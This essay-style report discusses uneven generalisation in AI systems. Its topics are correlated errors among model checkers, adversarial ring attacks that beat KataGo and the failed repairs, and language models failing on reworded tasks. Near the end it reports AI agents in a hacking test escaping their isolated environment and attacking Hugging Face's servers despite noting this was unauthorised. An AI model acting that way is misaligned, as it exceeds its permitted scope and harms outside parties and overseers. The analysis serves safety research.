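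In verdicts obtained by applying probes to the models' internal states, errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, two models from the same family would both accept 4.2% of them, and two from different families 3.3%. Independent errors would give 1%. The measured rates of joint error differed just as little. With one kind of probe they fell from 9.8% within a family to 8.9% across families, and with another they were slightly higher across families. A more accurate checker usually helps more than one from a different family.

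*AI-rithmetic* found that a model's errors at close carries look largely independent of one another within a sum. If these errors also vary between attempts, asking the same question twice would expose many of them. The paper compared only positions within an answer, so it did not test whether errors vary between attempts.

### Go programs that lose to a ring of stones

The clearest case outside arithmetic comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones, and they capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the research began, learned by playing against itself, and it searches through possible continuations before each move.

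Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights. It won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting.

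The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. More search helps, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million search steps per move. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists positions in which KataGo missed the correct move even after a billion steps.

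A Go expert on the team also learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally guarantee it a win. By contrast, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞.

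KataGo's failure on large rings of stones looks a lot like a lost carry in arithmetic. Its developer suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which works on ordinary groups but fails on large rings. For example, a network might pass a count of a group's empty neighbouring points from stone to stone. This gives the right total for a branching group, but it can count the same points repeatedly around a ring. Large rings are rare in normal games, so self-play training does little to push the network towards a better method. This account is plausible but not established, because no one has traced the circuit.

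Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, which was to start a small share of its training games from positions containing rings. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points, with a transformer. They then trained new attackers against each repaired program:

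| Repair | New attacker's win rate | Search steps per move by the repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 version) | 65% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 version) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | 78% | 65,536 |

All four of these attackers used rings. The first two repairs worked well against the attacks they had trained on, and the December 2023 version never lost to the original adversary. But the new attackers changed details such as the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. Human players barely notice these differences, and a novice can learn to defend against all the variants. The repaired programs had apparently learned to recognise particular rings rather than rings in general.

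The transformer result suggests that convolutional networks are not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays against opponents like itself may never have to correct a mistake they all make.

The repairs made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a separately trained attacker won 81% of games against KataGo at 512 search steps per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Few users would have found the problem by accident. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and Gleave's team knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. Finding it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. A weakness can therefore go undiscovered through years of ordinary use until somebody has a reason to look for it, and afterwards anyone can copy the method.

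### Language models and small changes to a task

The researchers can name the class of cases in which Go systems fail. Evidence about language models on everyday tasks is less precise, but it also suggests uneven competence.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion weights, on pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Each claim was given in a separate prompt. After the researchers corrected for the models' general tendency to say yes, two models both accepted about 13% of the false claims in their written answers. In 30% to 78% of those cases, both had also accepted the true opposite. Changing one word was therefore often enough to make these models go from right to wrong, even though the question tested the same fact.

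Whether a model answers correctly can also depend on the format of the question. When Chen took graduate-level science questions from a multiple-choice test called GPQA-Diamond and asked models to answer in their own words, all of them failed on the same 12.7% of questions. He attributes these shared failures to the format, since the subject had not changed. Luck may explain part of the difference, because when dozens of models choose among four options, at least one will often guess right, and free-form answers remove that chance.

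Both studies show that success on one wording of a task is weak evidence of success on another, which is enough to cause trouble for a user. But neither identifies a procedure that works on one version of a task and fails on the other, so they don't establish partial generalisation in the sense that the addition studies do.

### What each remedy needs

The main remedies require different things and miss different errors:

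| Remedy | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests built from the task's structure | A list of awkward cases | Cases nobody has listed |
| An automated search for failures | Many trials and a clear sign of failure | Weaknesses the search doesn't reach |
| More training data on rare cases | Examples of them, and a network that can learn the right method | Variants of those cases |
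| A calculator or other exact tool | A model that uses it and copies the result correctly | A badly chosen calculation |
| An error detector | Known errors to learn from | Errors of an unfamiliar kind |
| Formal checking | An exact statement of what counts as correct | A statement that doesn't match what the user wanted |

Tests built from the structure of the task take the least work of these methods, and should come first when someone understands the task well enough to write them. For addition, it is enough to know that a carry passes through any column whose digits sum to 9. Nobody knew in advance which Go positions to test, and an automated search found the weakness. The search needed a clear sign of failure, which in Go is a lost game, and many tasks don't have one.

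Extra training data could not teach long carries to a one-layer addition network, and in Go it protected against known attacks much better than against new ones. The Google paper *AI-rithmetic* questions whether fixing weaknesses one at a time, as people discover them, can ever produce a reliable general-purpose system. The Go results support this doubt, since even a single well-understood weakness kept coming back in new forms.

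Error detectors are also less accurate on unfamiliar data. Gorbett and colleagues trained one to find false claims among those that two models had both accepted. Given a false claim and a true one, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on the kind of data it was trained on, but only 64% to 66% of the time on new datasets. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probes that detect errors in sums are limited too, because they raise many false alarms when errors are rare.

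Of the remedies discussed here, only calculators and formal checks can make a whole class of error impossible. A calculator does the arithmetic in place of the network, and a formal check rejects any answer that fails an exact test. The network can still make errors in the steps that only it performs, such as deciding which numbers to add.

### From sums to judgement and conduct

The practical problem is shrinking for arithmetic. The best models of late 2026 rarely get a long sum wrong, and nobody has to rely on a model's unaided arithmetic when a calculator is available. The argument about trust matters more for tasks with no equivalent tool, such as deciding whether a contract contains an unusual clause. Nobody can compute the right answer to every input for such tasks or list the hard cases in advance, so failures would be harder to find than missed carries in a sum.

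People's competence is uneven too. An accountant who adds perfectly may still overlook a forged invoice. Institutions depend on such people, but they have had a long time to learn where people go wrong, and they assign second reviewers partly because two people tend to miss different things. Kohli's data give some support to this. The formula that valued nine models at 2.18 votes gave a figure of 5.79 for human annotators. A deployed model also exposes every user to the same weakness at once. But a company that manages to repair its model repairs it for everybody, whereas each new accountant has to learn about forged invoices separately.

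Part of the argument holds even if small arithmetic networks tell us nothing about whether a large model will be honest or stay within its instructions. The 3/*n* bound applies to conduct as well as to sums. If a company runs 10,000 test conversations and sees no serious misconduct, up to 300 conversations in every million could still contain some, and more if users behave differently from the testers. The evidence on shared errors also comes directly from language models. Developers already use them to check and monitor other models, and the studies by Kim, Kohli and Gorbett measured how often such checkers are wrong together, though mostly on factual questions and text classification rather than on dangerous behaviour.

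The Go results extend the argument to strategic play against an opponent who is looking for weaknesses, so they are relevant to any system that people have a motive to attack. They do not show that a language model's refusal to help with a crime, for example, has a gap like KataGo's.

A model may have learned honesty or obedience the way a small network learned addition, with some describable class of situations left out, though this is only an analogy. The essay *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* considers a recent case in which AI agents broke out of their isolated environment during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company outside the scope of the task. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was potentially out of scope and arguably unauthorised, then continued. Outside investigators found that other agents often recognised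 the same problem but rarely stopped because of it.

The agent's behaviour does not look much like a lost carry, because the agent had written down the relevant objection, whereas a one-layer network that answers 445 + 555 wrongly has never worked out the carry. The essay's author, who had spent months studying a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers, claims only a connection in method. Some explanations of that network looked convincing on the examples that suggested them but failed on new ones, so the author asks for similar tests before anyone says the agent "knew" it was breaking the rules. For instance, if researchers found an internal signal for "this is unauthorised", it should predict whether an agent stops, even when the wording and task change, and altering it should change what the agent does.

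To test for partial generalisation in conduct, researchers would also need to name in advance the class of situations where they expect failures, as was done for addition with columns that sum to 9. For example, they might suspect that agents respect a limit stated in their instructions but ignore one they have to infer from two separate documents. They could then compare matched cases of both kinds to see whether violations are more common when the limit has to be inferred.
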